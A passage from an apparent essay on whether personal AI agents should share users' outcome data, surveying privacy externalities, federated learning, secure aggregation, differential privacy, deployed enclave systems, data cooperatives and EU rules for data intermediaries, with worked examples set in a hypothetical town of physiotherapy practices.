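$$0.4 + \frac{(1-0.4)^2}{2-0.4} = 0.4 + 0.225 = 0.625$$

So once Ben has shared, Ana's own data reveal only another 0.225 about her. Suppose that a full unit of information about either nurse is worth 1 to the platform, and that each nurse would pay 2 to prevent its loss. Both should then keep their data. If they had nothing in common, they would, because the platform would have to pay Ana 1.00 for information worth 0.50 to it. But since they are alike, the platform can offer each of them just 0.45, with these results for Ana:

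| Who shares | Platform learns about Ana | Her loss of privacy | Her payment | Her balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ben | 0.400 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Only Ana | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| Both | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.45 | −0.80 |

If Ana expects Ben to share, she loses 0.80 whether she accepts or refuses, so a cent more would persuade her. Ben is in the same position. The platform pays 0.90 for information worth 1.25 and makes 0.35, while the nurses lose 1.60 between them. Both consented and neither made a mistake, but they would have been better off if nobody had asked them to share. The low price they accept is poor evidence of how much they value privacy.

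The result depends on what each nurse expects of the other. If Ana were sure Ben would refuse, she would refuse too, but Acemoglu and colleagues assume the platform gets the outcome it prefers when more than one is possible. Ana and Ben could protect themselves by agreeing to refuse. To break their pact, the platform would have to pay one of them 1.00 and the other 0.45, which is more than the information is worth to it.

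Such pacts are harder to keep among thousands of strangers. In the full model, people who care little about privacy always sell their data, which also reveals information about similar people who care a lot. If enough people care a lot, closing the data market makes society better off. Competition between platforms doesn't reliably fix the problem and can make it worse. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) studies a case closer to that of an agent company. A firm discloses data it already holds, and this changes the prices that people who have never dealt with it pay elsewhere.

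This is the best argument for a general rule against sharing, but it gives an individual user little reason to keep outcomes private, since Ana loses 0.80 even if her agent sends nothing.

### When other people's data help

Acemoglu and colleagues treat everything the platform learns about a user as a loss to that user. But people in a pool also learn from one another. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, include both effects. In their model, consumers are unsure how much a product is worth to them, and a company collects what each of them knows and shares it with all the consumers and with the seller. Other people's data help a consumer to decide how much to buy, but also help the seller to charge that consumer as much as possible. The net effect on a consumer of everyone else's sharing is

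$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(G_{\text{all}} - G_{\text{own}}) - \tfrac{3}{8}\,G_{\text{others}}$$

Each *G* is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in the product's value to this consumer that a set of data can predict. *G*<sub>own</sub> is based only on what the consumer knows, *G*<sub>others</sub> on everyone else's data, and *G*<sub>all</sub> on both.

If many consumers value the product equally and each already knows exactly what it is worth, they have nothing to learn from one another, but the seller learns everything. All three numbers are then 1, and the effect is −0.375. If consumers know little on their own, so that *G*<sub>own</sub> is 0.1 while the other two numbers are close to 1, the effect is +0.075. The effect is zero when *G*<sub>own</sub> is 0.25. Someone choosing their first physiotherapist is probably below that level, while someone who buys the same coffee every week is well above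 it.

Bergemann and colleagues also describe a case, with health as an example, in which other people's data always help. Patients may have unrelated needs for a therapy but all misjudge its risks in the same way. Pooling their data lets them find and correct the shared error, but the seller can't infer any one patient's need from the others' data. *G*<sub>others</sub> is then zero, and with a *G*<sub>own</sub> of 0.1 and a large pool, the benefit is about 0.45.

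In this model, the harm comes entirely from personal pricing. If all 20 practices in the hypothetical town charge everyone $60 a session, the negative term disappears and patients only gain from one another's results. The effect also depends on which part of the record is shared. An outcome mainly reveals something about the practice, whereas the options a patient rejected as too expensive reveal what similar patients can afford.

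Removing a patient's name protects that patient, but not the people who resemble them. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that an intermediary remove anything in each person's data that reveals something about others before passing the data on. That might work for advertising, but it could remove most of the value from a pool of treatment outcomes, because one patient's recovery is useful to another only to the extent that the two are alike.

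## The case for sharing only totals and averages

Totals and averages show what similar people have in common and can keep each patient's answers hidden. Supporters of this approach want agents to learn from one another without any agent or server reading individual reports. Engineers developed several of the tools for this while training phone keyboard software on private messages.

### One round of federated learning

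A model can take account of differences between patients, such as age, work and recent surgery, which a plain count of recoveries ignores. Federated learning trains such a model while the details stay on users' devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google. In the town, one round of training would go like this:

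1. The server picks some agents at random and sends them the current model, which is a list of numbers called weights.
2. Each agent compares the model's predictions with its own user's outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.
3. The agent sends back the adjusted weights and keeps the outcomes.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each agent in proportion to its number of outcomes. The average is the starting point for the next round.

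Suppose the weight for recent surgery starts at 0.20. An agent with one outcome moves it to 0.30, and an agent with three outcomes moves it to 0.10. The new weight is the average of these two values, with each counted once per outcome, or (1 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.10) / 4 = 0.15. McMahan and colleagues found that training needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds when devices made many small adjustments before replying than when they made one.

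The method suits small models. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google, 2024) reported that working systems could reliably train models with millions of weights. The language models that run personal agents have billions, but a model that predicts recovery from a few facts about the patient would be well within the limit. However, the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the original work on federated learning didn't test it on language-model agents or their memories.

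Adjusted weights can also reveal private facts. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that in some simple text models, the weights show exactly which words the user typed. But the server doesn't need to see each user's weights, because it uses only their average.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets a server add up numbers it can't read. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version designed for phones. Each pair of users agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One user adds the mask to their value, and the other subtracts it from theirs.

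Suppose Dina and Farah recovered, which counts as 1, and Emil didn't, which counts as 0. Dina and Emil agree on the mask 7, Dina and Farah on 4, and Emil and Farah on 9. All arithmetic wraps around at 10, so 12 becomes 2 and −12 becomes 8.

| Patient | True answer | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1 | +7 and +4 | 2 |
| Emil | 0 | −7 and +9 | 2 |
| Farah | 1 | −4 and −9 | 8 |

The server adds 2, 2 and 8 to get 12 and keeps only the last digit, 2, which is the correct number of recoveries. Dina and Emil both sent a 2, although only Dina recovered. Because the masks are random, each person is equally likely to send any digit whether or not they recovered, so a single message gives the server no information about its sender's outcome.

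If Farah's phone loses its connection, the other two messages add up to 4, which is meaningless because her masks are missing. Bonawitz and colleagues have users give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so those still online can help the server remove the leftover masks. But then a dishonest server could pretend Farah had dropped out, collect her masks and read her answer. To prevent this, each user also adds a private mask. The others will help the server remove either Farah's shared masks or her private one, but never both. The protocol still works if up to a third of the users drop out.

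In a group this small, the sum can still reveal information about individuals. Masks also hide false answers, which makes cheating harder to detect.

### What epsilon promises

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Let *D* be the town's data and *D′* the same data with one patient's answer changed. A method *M* for producing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

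$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stronger the guarantee. At ε = 0, the results don't depend on any one patient's answer. At ε = 1, changing one answer makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Suppose an employer thinks there is an even chance that a certain nurse's knee has healed, and knows every other patient's answer. After seeing the published total, the employer could be at most 73% sure either way. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

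If the total is high, the employer can still conclude that the nurse probably recovered too. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the employer could draw the same conclusion if the nurse's agent had sent nothing.

### Noise on the server or on the phone

A trusted server can collect the true answers, count the recoveries and add random noise to the count before publishing it. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the server can use noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 patients. Practice 7's 31 recoveries might be published as 29.8 or 32.3. Dividing the standard deviation by 50 patients gives an error of about 0.028 in the recovery rate.

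The noise is small compared with the error from chance. If the true recovery rate at a practice is 0.5, the rate among 50 patients will typically differ from it by about 0.071 by chance alone. Adding the noise raises the total error only to 0.076.

If users don't trust the server, each agent can randomise its own answer before sending it. At ε = 1 it gives the true answer with probability 0.73 and the opposite with probability 0.27. The server knows these probabilities, so it can correct for them:

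$$\text{estimated recovery rate} = \frac{\text{share of yes answers} - 0.269}{0.462}$$

If 62% of patients recovered, about 56% of the answers will be yes, and the formula converts this back to 62%. But dividing by 0.462 more than doubles the random error. The table gives typical errors at ε = 1 for a true rate of 0.5, assuming the number of patients at each practice is public.

| Reports | Chance alone | Noise from a trusted server | Chance and server noise together | Total error if each agent randomises |
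|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.212 | 0.342 |
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.028 | 0.076 | 0.153 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0014 | 0.016 | 0.034 |

Suppose one practice heals 60% of its patients, another heals 40%, and each has 50 reports. An agent that picks the practice with the better record is right about 98% of the time if no noise is added to the reports. It is right about 97% of the time if a trusted server adds the noise, but only about 82% of the time if agents randomise their own answers. With randomised answers, it would need about 234 reports per practice to be as accurate as it is with 50 true ones.

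Either method works for privately judging an airline or a booking site with thousands of customers. Judging a practice with 50 patients requires a trusted server or an equivalent. Even that isn't enough for a therapist with ten patients, because the noise is almost as large as the error from chance. The same applies to a larger practice whose patients are split by complaint into groups of ten.

Randomising the answer also doesn't hide the rest of the message. "Practice 7: no" reveals that the user had physiotherapy, whether or not the "no" is true. An agent could hide this with secure aggregation by sending a masked entry for each of the 20 practices, with zeros for the ones its user never visited.

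Agents can also combine the two methods by adding a little noise to their answers and then masking them. The server sees only the total, which contains enough combined noise to protect each user. In theory, this is nearly as accurate as using a trusted server, but users don't have to trust the server. Daly and colleagues report that Google used this method to train a text-selection feature on Android phones, but that the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal privacy guarantee.

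### When an agent reports every week

Noise protects users less each time an agent reports. If a server published the number of recoveries at Practice 7 every week for a year, with fresh noise on the same 50 answers, a reader could average the 52 figures and typically get within 0.2 of the true count.

The values of ε generally add up across all the results that include a person's data. An agent that reports a different purchase each week at ε = 1 still protects each purchase at that level, but it gives less protection to a fact that affects all of them, such as a chronic illness. After four weeks the total is 4, and someone who began with even odds that the person had the illness could become 98% sure. After a year the total is 52, and the guarantee offers practically no protection.

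Better accounting helps if each week's loss is small. Dubey and Pentland (2020), in *Differentially-Private Federated Linear Bandits*, use a standard formula for the total after *k* reports:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

Here δ is a small allowance for results that break the limit. With δ at one in a million, the formula gives a total of about 4.3 for 52 reports at ε = 0.1, compared with 5.2 by simple addition. At ε = 1 the formula gives a higher total than simple addition, so it doesn't help.

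An operator could instead set a yearly budget of ε = 1. If the weekly values simply add up, each report would get an ε of 1/52, and a trusted server would have to add noise of about 74 patients to each count, which is more patients than Practice 7 has. The operator would therefore have to report less often or promise weaker privacy. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a technical guide, recommends protecting everything a user contributes rather than each item separately, because each user's data are already together on one device. Users learn very little from an advertised ε of 1 unless they are also told whether it covers one purchase, one week or one person.

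### Learning together which option to try

A patient learns only about the practice they choose, so an agent has to weigh the practice with the best record so far against others that have few reports but might be better. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

Dubey and Pentland developed an early differentially private method for agents to solve such problems together. They assume an option's expected payoff is a weighted sum of its features, with the same unknown weights for every agent. Each agent keeps running sums of the features of the options it chose and the results. From time to time, all the agents add noise to their sums and send them to a controller, which returns the combined total. Each agent then estimates the highest plausible payoff for each option and picks the option with the highest estimate, so options with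 little evidence may also be chosen.

The usual measure of success is regret, the payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. If *M* agents each make *T* choices alone, their total regret grows roughly as *M*√*T*. If they share everything, it grows roughly as √(*MT*), so 100 agents cut their regret to about a tenth. Dubey and Pentland concluded that private sharing has the same advantage, with regret growing as √(*MT*/ε).

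Zhou and Chowdhury (2023), in *On Differentially Private Federated Linear Contextual Bandits*, found mistakes in this work. The original analysis counted the noise from only one agent, although all *M* agents add noise. The corrected total regret grows as *M*<sup>3/4</sup>√(*T*/ε), so each of 100 agents sharing data would still have about a third of the regret it would have alone, ignoring constants and the effect of ε.

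The method also leaked private data through its timing. Agents exchanged data as soon as any agent's raw data met a public condition, so in a group of two, an agent whose own data hadn't met the condition could tell that the other's had. Zhou and Chowdhury fixed this by having agents exchange data on a set schedule. They also showed that an intermediary that shuffles the messages before the server sees them can restore the growth rate that Dubey and Pentland claimed.

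Dubey and Pentland's simulated agents made ten million choices each, far more than anyone makes when choosing a physiotherapist. Their agents also resemble hospitals more than personal agents, since each one serves a new person every time and the privacy guarantee covers a single interaction. *Federated Linear Contextual Bandits with User-level Differential Privacy* (2023) protects everything a user contributes, and its upper limit on regret is more encouraging for large pools, because the regret added by privacy shrinks as more agents join.

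### What companies have deployed

Google has trained more than thirty language models for its Gboard keyboard with federated learning and differential privacy. According to Daly and colleagues, ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with a δ of one in ten billion. The lowest value gives a strong privacy guarantee, but the highest allows one person's data to make a result almost 900,000 times as likely.

Google's newer systems get the accuracy of a trusted server by using an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the server's operator can't look into. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Gboard uses one to find words missing from its dictionary. The phone encrypts the words and attaches a list of the programs that may process them. A key service in another enclave gives the decryption key only to those programs, which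 add noise to the counts and release only words that enough people have typed. The code is public, so outsiders can check what it does. The key service also prevents the same program from being run repeatedly on the data to average out the noise.

Gboard had previously added the noise on each phone. That took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users. The enclave system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with a much smaller ε. These are the published figures for this and similar systems:

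| System | What it counts | Where the noise comes in | Published ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, old method | New words | On the phone | 10 per device per day |
| Gboard, new method | New words | In an enclave | 1.1 per device per week |
| Google Recorder | Topics of recordings | In an enclave | 1 |
| Android SafetyCore | How well safety features work | While unlocking the total | None in the announcement |
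| Apple's Genmoji | Popular requests for custom emoji | On the phone | None in the announcement |

Even 1.1 per week could add up to 57 over a year for a phone that contributed every week.

Recorder comes closest to what a pool of agents' reports would need, because it starts from free text. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a small language model inside the enclave sorts transcripts into topics such as business meetings or reminders, and only noisy totals come out. Developers can also have the model judge whether users seem frustrated or whether the app's summaries are accurate. The technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), explains that the system protects each upload separately. The ε of 1 therefore covers a whole user only if that user's phone uploads once,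 although Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as applying to each user. The team planned to add protection per user per week.

The system can handle far more data than the town would produce. According to slides from a 2026 USENIX conference, Google's largest batches had about 100,000 inputs, although larger language models were still too slow and needed too much memory.

An attacker can sometimes infer what is inside an enclave from side channels, such as how long a program takes to run. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) therefore combines an enclave with secure aggregation for SafetyCore, so that individual values stay encrypted even if the enclave fails. Each phone sends a single message, whereas older protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds.

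*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's own enclave system, so the engineering exists at a company with many personal agents. But these systems all help a company improve its own products. None collects outcomes about sellers or passes the totals to other people's agents.

### Counting the reasons for failure

Critics object that totals leave out the reasons for failure. A practice that treats people badly and one that takes on difficult knees could have the same total, but a patient with a difficult knee should avoid the first and perhaps choose the second. Language models playing cooperation games also did worse when they received only scores instead of written gossip.

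Proponents reply that agents can count reasons too. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) starts with a fixed list of themes. For the town, these might be late appointments, billing errors and difficult cases. A trusted operator runs a program that divides each report among a few themes, with a total weight of at most 1, so a complaint about lateness and billing might add 0.5 to each. The program can also cap the total weight of one user's reports. The operator adds noise to the sums and gives the leading themes to a language model, which writes a summary without seeing the reports. Another program rejects the summary if it mentions a theme or makes a comparison that the noisy sums don't support. Razeghi tested this system on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and on Amazon and Yelp reviews.

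At ε = 1, the noise on each theme would again have a standard deviation of about 1.4. If late appointments at Practice 7 had a total weight of 12, the published figure would be between 9 and 15 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for an agent to warn a patient who hates waiting.

A fixed list misses problems that nobody expected. *Urania* (2025) addresses this in summaries of chatbot use by forming groups from the conversations themselves. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Urania clusters conversations with a noisy method, adds noise to the keyword counts in each cluster, and has a language model write a description from the top keywords. The results were still worse than summaries made without privacy protection, and the privacy guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a user has said.

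Apple uses another method to learn what kinds of emails people write. It invents emails and sends numerical descriptions of them to the phones of users who have opted in. Each phone picks the one closest to its user's recent emails, and Apple learns only which ones are picked most often overall. A pool could do the same with invented complaints about physiotherapists, and add new ones whenever none fitted well.

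Some researchers would rather let agents share text after removing the private parts. In *Federated Recommender Agents* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each agent writes short general lessons from its user's choices, for example that someone who keeps returning to one interest will probably continue with it. A server merges these lessons and sends them back, while the user's history stays on the device. This improved recommendations in three product areas. But the server reads every lesson, and only an instruction to the language model keeps personal details out. The model also has to leave out the names of specific items, so the lessons couldn't warn anyone about Practice 7.

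Counting reasons works for common problems but not for rare, serious ones. If one of 50 patients leaves Practice 7 with a torn ligament, that report adds only 1 to the total, which can't be reliably distinguished from noise of 1.4. A better algorithm can't fix this, because any guarantee that hides whether a particular patient reported an injury must also hide the injury when only one patient reported it. A pool that published only private totals would need another way to report such cases.

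## The case for sharing through a cooperative the users own

A noisy total would hide a patient who left Practice 7 with a torn ligament. Someone could ask that patient for permission to warn others, but the patient might want to know who was asking. Supporters of data cooperatives think the main question about any pool of outcome data is who controls it. Whoever does could use the same data to help patients find a good practice or to help an insurer cut its costs, so these supporters want the users to own the organisation in charge.

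User ownership would weaken two of the arguments for keeping outcomes private. Consumer Reports' strict loyalty test rules out uses of data that don't directly benefit the user, but members of a cooperative benefit from one another's reports. The two nurses, who lost out because each expected the other to sell, would also be safer if one organisation negotiated for both.

### How a cooperative answers a question

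*Data Cooperatives* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2019) describes a group of people who voluntarily pool their personal data for their own benefit. One of its examples is ride-hailing drivers, who can't easily find out whether other drivers earn more on similar routes.

The records don't end up in one place. Each member has a personal data store, either at the cooperative or on a server of the member's choice, and can delete data from it or suspend access to it. Anyone with a question has to send a program to the data:

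1. A company, a researcher or the cooperative itself proposes a program that would answer the question.
2. The cooperative checks the program for bias and privacy violations, explains to members in plain language what it does, and asks their permission to run it.
3. The program runs inside each member's store, and the records stay there.
4. The questioner receives one combined answer, which should be too coarse for anyone to match with other data and identify a member.

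Secure aggregation and differential privacy would both fit into the last step. A program may give an answer about a single person only with that person's fully informed consent, so the cooperative could ask the patient with the torn ligament for permission to warn others.

Members elect the leadership and agree on the bylaws, and the cooperative has a legal duty to put members first. Hardjono and Pentland want it to learn what members need and use that knowledge to negotiate better services and discounts, rather than make money from the data. It could also vouch for members who ask. A patient disputing a bill, for example, could have the cooperative sign a statement that six appointments took place, without handing over a calendar. The statement would expire quickly and be valid only for that purpose.

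A later review with the same short title, *Data Cooperatives* (2025), adds that the cooperative manages the pool but doesn't own it. Members keep the rights to their data, and the cooperative enforces the rules they agreed on.

### Trusts, unions and a market for memories

Janssen, Cloete and Singh use the term "data intermediaries" for organisations that stand between people and those who want their data. Of these, the data trust is most like a cooperative. People hand control of their data to trustees, who have a legal duty to act in their interests but usually aren't elected by them. That may suit people who wouldn't vote. A data union bargains with companies over data much as a trade union bargains over wages, and the companies may keep the data. Some data unions sell their members' data as a bundle and divide the proceeds.

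Users could also sell their agents' memories one by one. In *MIRIX*, Wang and Chen (2025) describe a memory system they built for AI agents. With the user's permission, its app takes a screenshot every 1.5 seconds and uses the screenshots to build a record of the user's life. Wang and Chen propose adding a marketplace where people trade memories directly with one another for digital tokens. Each user would choose which memories to share, sell or withhold. They suggest that people might sell life advice or productivity tricks, groups might build up a joint memory about a subject such as pet care, and fans might subscribe to an AI persona based on a celebrity's memories.

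This market would give users control over their own memories but not over what similar people reveal about them. They could therefore sell too cheaply, as the two nurses did. A cooperative negotiating for both nurses would ask for at least 2.50, the total value of the privacy they would lose. That is twice what the data were worth to the platform, so there would be no sale. The cooperative could protect them only if both had joined, since it can't stop a nonmember from selling.

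### An insurer asks the town a question

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people with personal agents in the hypothetical town form a cooperative. It would have about 30 outcomes for each physiotherapy practice. Members' agents can ask it for free which practices do best. A practice can pay $100 a year to see its own recovery rate and the town's average, but it can't find out which patients said what.

A health insurer then offers $6,000 a year to learn how many knee patients recover at each practice. The members' committee that checks questions rejects the request because the groups are too small to keep patients anonymous. If a fifth of patients come about a knee, each practice has treated only about six of them. The committee offers recovery rates for all complaints together instead. It also worries that the insurer will stop paying for practices that take on difficult cases, so it adds a contract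 term forbidding the insurer from using the figures to drop a practice or set a premium. The insurer accepts these terms but halves its offer to $3,000 a year, or $5 per member.

The committee puts the contract to a vote. Only 72 members take part, and it passes by 40 to 32, so 7% of the membership has approved a deal for the whole cooperative. The vote lets the cooperative make the deal, but each member still has to agree before the program reads their data. In Europe, that consent would have to be explicit because these are health data. If all 32 opponents refuse, the insurer gets figures based on at most 568 people.

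A member can leave later and take their records with them. Future answers will then exclude that person, but the insurer keeps the figures it has already bought. Leaving can also reveal the member's outcome. If the cooperative published exact counts and Practice 7 went from 19 recoveries among 30 patients to 18 among 29, anyone who knew who had left would know that this person had recovered. To prevent this, the cooperative would have to add noise to the counts or wait to update them until several members had joined or left.

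The vote also involves very little money. If all 20 practices subscribe, the cooperative earns $5,000 a year. A typical data intermediary has fixed costs of about €250,000 a year, including €150,000 for two and a half staff, according to an official European estimate. Volunteers could do the work for less, but a cooperative with those costs would need more than 30,000 members if it earned the same amount per member as the town's cooperative.

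### What real cooperatives have achieved

MIDATA, a Swiss nonprofit cooperative, stores people's health data and lets them contribute it to medical research. According to MIDATA's *My Data*, only the account holder can open a record, the platform logs every access, and members can withdraw their data at any time. MIDATA's *Become a member* explains that members vote on the articles of association, the board and the auditors. Members elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests, and each person then decides case by case whether to share. The cooperative doesn't pay people for contributing data, which it compares to donating blood, and it puts any profit back into the platform.

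Online Info .ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, a copy of the cooperative's company record, listed it as active in June 2026. MIDATA shows that a cooperative can hold sensitive data under its members' control for years, but its members use it to help researchers, whereas people would use a pool of agents' outcomes to make choices such as which clinic to visit. Case-by-case consent also works better for an occasional study than for an agent that records twenty outcomes a week.

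Driver's Seat, an American cooperative for ride-hailing and delivery drivers, came much closer to such a pool. Its free app connected to the apps that drivers worked for, such as Uber, and automatically collected most of the data on their time, miles and pay. Drivers could then see which company paid best in their area and at what hours.

*Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands*, Orchi's account for the funder, gives the best available figures. The app grew from 2,000 users in September 2021 to more than 5,000 at the end of 2022 and had tracked over 5 million trips since 2019. Drivers reported that their income rose by 13% on average, a large gain for people on low pay. But the figure is self-reported, and drivers who choose to track their earnings might have found better-paid work without the app. One driver in San Diego, whose pay could fall as low as $4 an hour, used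 the app to test whether longer rides paid better.

Drivers paid nothing, so Driver's Seat needed other income. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reports that it sold access to aggregate data to local governments, and the Mozilla Foundation's *gig workers find solidarity through data* also lists regulators and developers as clients. Cities wanted the data to plan parking and reduce congestion, and they couldn't get it from the ride-hailing companies. Driver's Seat also received grants and backing from investors, but this wasn't enough to make it secure. Its entry in the Platform Co-op Directory, last updated in March 2024, describes the project in the past tense, places it in a phase of "reflection and introspection", and lists finding funding among its challenges. Driver's Seat had probably wound down by then, although the entry doesn't record a closure.

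### Cooperatives for users of AI

Researchers have barely begun to connect cooperatives with personal agents. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies the ways communities could govern each part of an AI system and finds that institutions for governing data are the most developed. It judges data cooperatives by the principles of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Cooperatives do well on two of them, because members can change the rules and contributors share in the benefits.

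In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig proposed in the *New York Times* that a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control the data people give to AI tools, and cited MIDATA as an example. Hitzig worried that AI companies might use this data to manipulate people as consumers. The proposal comes close to a cooperative for personal agents, but it would protect what users tell an AI company. A cooperative that pools outcome data would also need rules about the sellers and therapists its reports describe, since they aren't members and have no vote.

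The companies that make the agents would also have to cooperate. Driver's Seat got its data by connecting to the gig companies' apps with each driver's permission. The town's cooperative would likewise need Muse or a dot to export outcomes in a form it could read, and Meta or OpenAI might prefer to keep that data to themselves.

### European rules for data intermediaries

The European Union's Data Governance Act, adopted in 2022, sets rules for such organisations and recognises data cooperatives as a type of intermediary. Their members are individuals or small businesses, and their main purpose is to help members exercise their rights over data, discuss how others should use it and negotiate terms. An intermediary must notify a national authority and provide its service through a separate legal entity. It must also stay neutral: it can pass data to others on its members' terms but can't use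 the data for its own purposes.

The town's cooperative would fit these rules awkwardly. The Act mainly concerns services that connect people who have data with people who want it, whereas the cooperative would compute recovery rates and sell them. Existing intermediaries have complained that the Act's limits on enriching data and analysing it across sectors make it hard to run a viable business. The EU expected 100 to 150 intermediaries, but only 27 had registered by November 2025, partly because many governments were slow to appoint the authorities in charge.

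That month the European Commission proposed looser rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Registration would become voluntary, and intermediaries would no longer need a separate legal entity. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft that member governments discussed in the spring, would still require providers to keep the intermediary service functionally separate from any paid extras. It would let public bodies fund intermediaries. It would also repeal the Data Governance Act and move the remaining rules into the Data Act. These changes could benefit the town's cooperative, which might cover its costs by selling members help with insurance disputes.

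EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the package gives intermediaries a "lighter trust architecture" and shifts power towards companies that hold data (EDRi, 2026). With voluntary registration, an agent company could run a pool and call it neutral without any authority checking the claim. Members of a real cooperative could at least vote out the board, so they would depend less on the regulator than users of a company's pool would.

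None of this was law by late October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed on their position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow, and that they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. A joint draft from two of the Parliament's committees has its own new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The Data Governance Act applies until the two sides agree.

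### Finding members and money

*From Community Network to Community Data* (2025) lists the main problems of data cooperatives as complex governance, costly setup and upkeep, and difficulty in growing. Driver's Seat's users were spread over more than 30 cities, an average of roughly 170 in each. A cooperative with 170 members in the hypothetical town would have eight or nine outcomes for each practice. It would be of little use to its first members, and few people would join to help later ones.

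Hardjono and Pentland propose starting with organisations that people have already joined. Almost 100 million Americans belonged to credit unions at the time of their proposal, and these member-owned banks already keep financial records for their members. Small credit unions also share the cost of computing by buying it from a common provider. MIDATA similarly supports new national and regional cooperatives that use its platform, so a town wouldn't have to build its own.

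Sharing a platform would reduce costs more than it would increase participation. Someone who joined a credit union for a car loan hasn't shown any interest in deciding what an insurer may ask about members' knees. Sharing a platform also doesn't produce income, and a cooperative that earns most of its money from one insurer will find it hard to refuse that insurer's next request. Public funding would reduce this pressure, but a government can withdraw a grant.

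### Keeping managers answerable

Most people whose data a cooperative uses may have no say in running it. MIDATA and Driver's Seat let people use the service without becoming members. The directory listed ten members for Driver's Seat, and if that was everyone with a vote, more than 99% of the app's users had none. Even where every user is a member, 40 people can decide for 600, as in the insurer's case. A practice could win a vote by persuading a few dozen patients to turn up.

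Defenders can reply that a vote matters less when each member can also leave or refuse to let their data be used to answer a given question. Personal agents could make voting easier by summarising each proposal and explaining how it would affect their user. But the company that makes the agent would then influence the cooperative's votes, including those on whether to share data with that company.

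Members can also lose control of the technology they depend on. This happened at The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing company in New York, though it isn't a data cooperative. *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* describes how the members became disconnected from the technology as the business tried to grow, and how the cooperative eventually lost access to the app developed on its initiative. The cooperative survived and is expanding into a federation.

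A data cooperative could guard against this by having its members, rather than a separate company, own the software and the contracts. MIDATA has published its platform's code under an open licence, so dissatisfied members could in principle set up a rival with the same software and their own records. They would still have to pay for servers and staff, and many would have to leave together, because an insurer would hardly notice one patient leaving.

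## How much pooled outcomes improve an agent's choices

Other people's outcomes help an agent most when its own user has little experience. How soon the user's own record becomes the better guide depends on how much people differ from one another.

### Own experience and other people's

Suppose half of a takeaway restaurant's customers enjoy 70% of their meals and the other half enjoy 30%, so the average rate is 0.5. An agent has to estimate its own user's rate without being told which half the user belongs to. Each customer's rate is 0.2 above or below the average, so the variance between people is 0.2², or 0.04. Each customer's enjoyment also varies from meal to meal, and this variance within a person is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, in either half.

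If the agent has one report from each of 50 other customers, it will estimate a rate of about 0.5. Chance variation in 50 yes-or-no answers gives this estimate a squared error of 0.25/50, or 0.005, and the difference between the user's rate and the average adds 0.04, for a total of 0.045. If the agent uses only its user's own *k* meals, the squared error is 0.21/*k*, which is 0.0525 after four meals and 0.042 after five. The user's own record is therefore more accurate once it includes at least five meals.

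Combining the two is better still. If the pool is so large that its average is practically exact, the agent should give the user's own record a weight of

$$\frac{k}{k + 5.25}$$

and give the pool the rest. The 5.25 is the variance within a person divided by the variance between people. If the user enjoyed four of the first five meals, the weight is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.65, about halfway between the user's 0.8 and the pool's 0.5.

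| User's own experiences | Squared error, own record only | Weight on own record | Squared error, own record and a very large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No record | 0 | 0.0400 |
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.16 | 0.0336 |
| 5 | 0.0420 | 0.49 | 0.0205 |
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.79 | 0.0083 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.95 | 0.0020 |

Pooling therefore matters most for choices that people rarely make. Someone who orders from a restaurant every week has tried it five times within about a month, but few people ever have five courses of physiotherapy, let alone five at the same practice.

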